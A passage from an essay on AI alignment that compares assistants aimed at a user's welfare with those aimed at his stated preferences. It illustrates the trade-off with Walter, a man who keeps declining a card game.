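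Edelman and colleagues argue that the dependence is mutual, because learning someone's preferences also requires some idea of what they might value. A researcher could ask a person to make endless comparisons, so they have to choose a few and need some idea of what is worth asking about. To discover whether someone values integrity, for instance, a researcher might ask what they would do when the truth would hurt a friend. A researcher with no concept of integrity would not think to ask. Similarly, a developer who asked Walter only which of two replies he liked better would never learn that he misses having someone to tell about his day.

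Both arguments seem correct, and together they make the choice of objective less stark. A developer who aims at welfare will still collect preferences, and one who aims at preferences will still need a view of which ones to ask about. They disagree about what to do when they have all the evidence and a person's preferences still appear to conflict with his welfare. If Walter understands his situation, has turned down the card game three times and is getting steadily worse, an assistant that aims at his welfare has a reason to keep trying, while one that aims to satisfy his preferences has a reason to stop.
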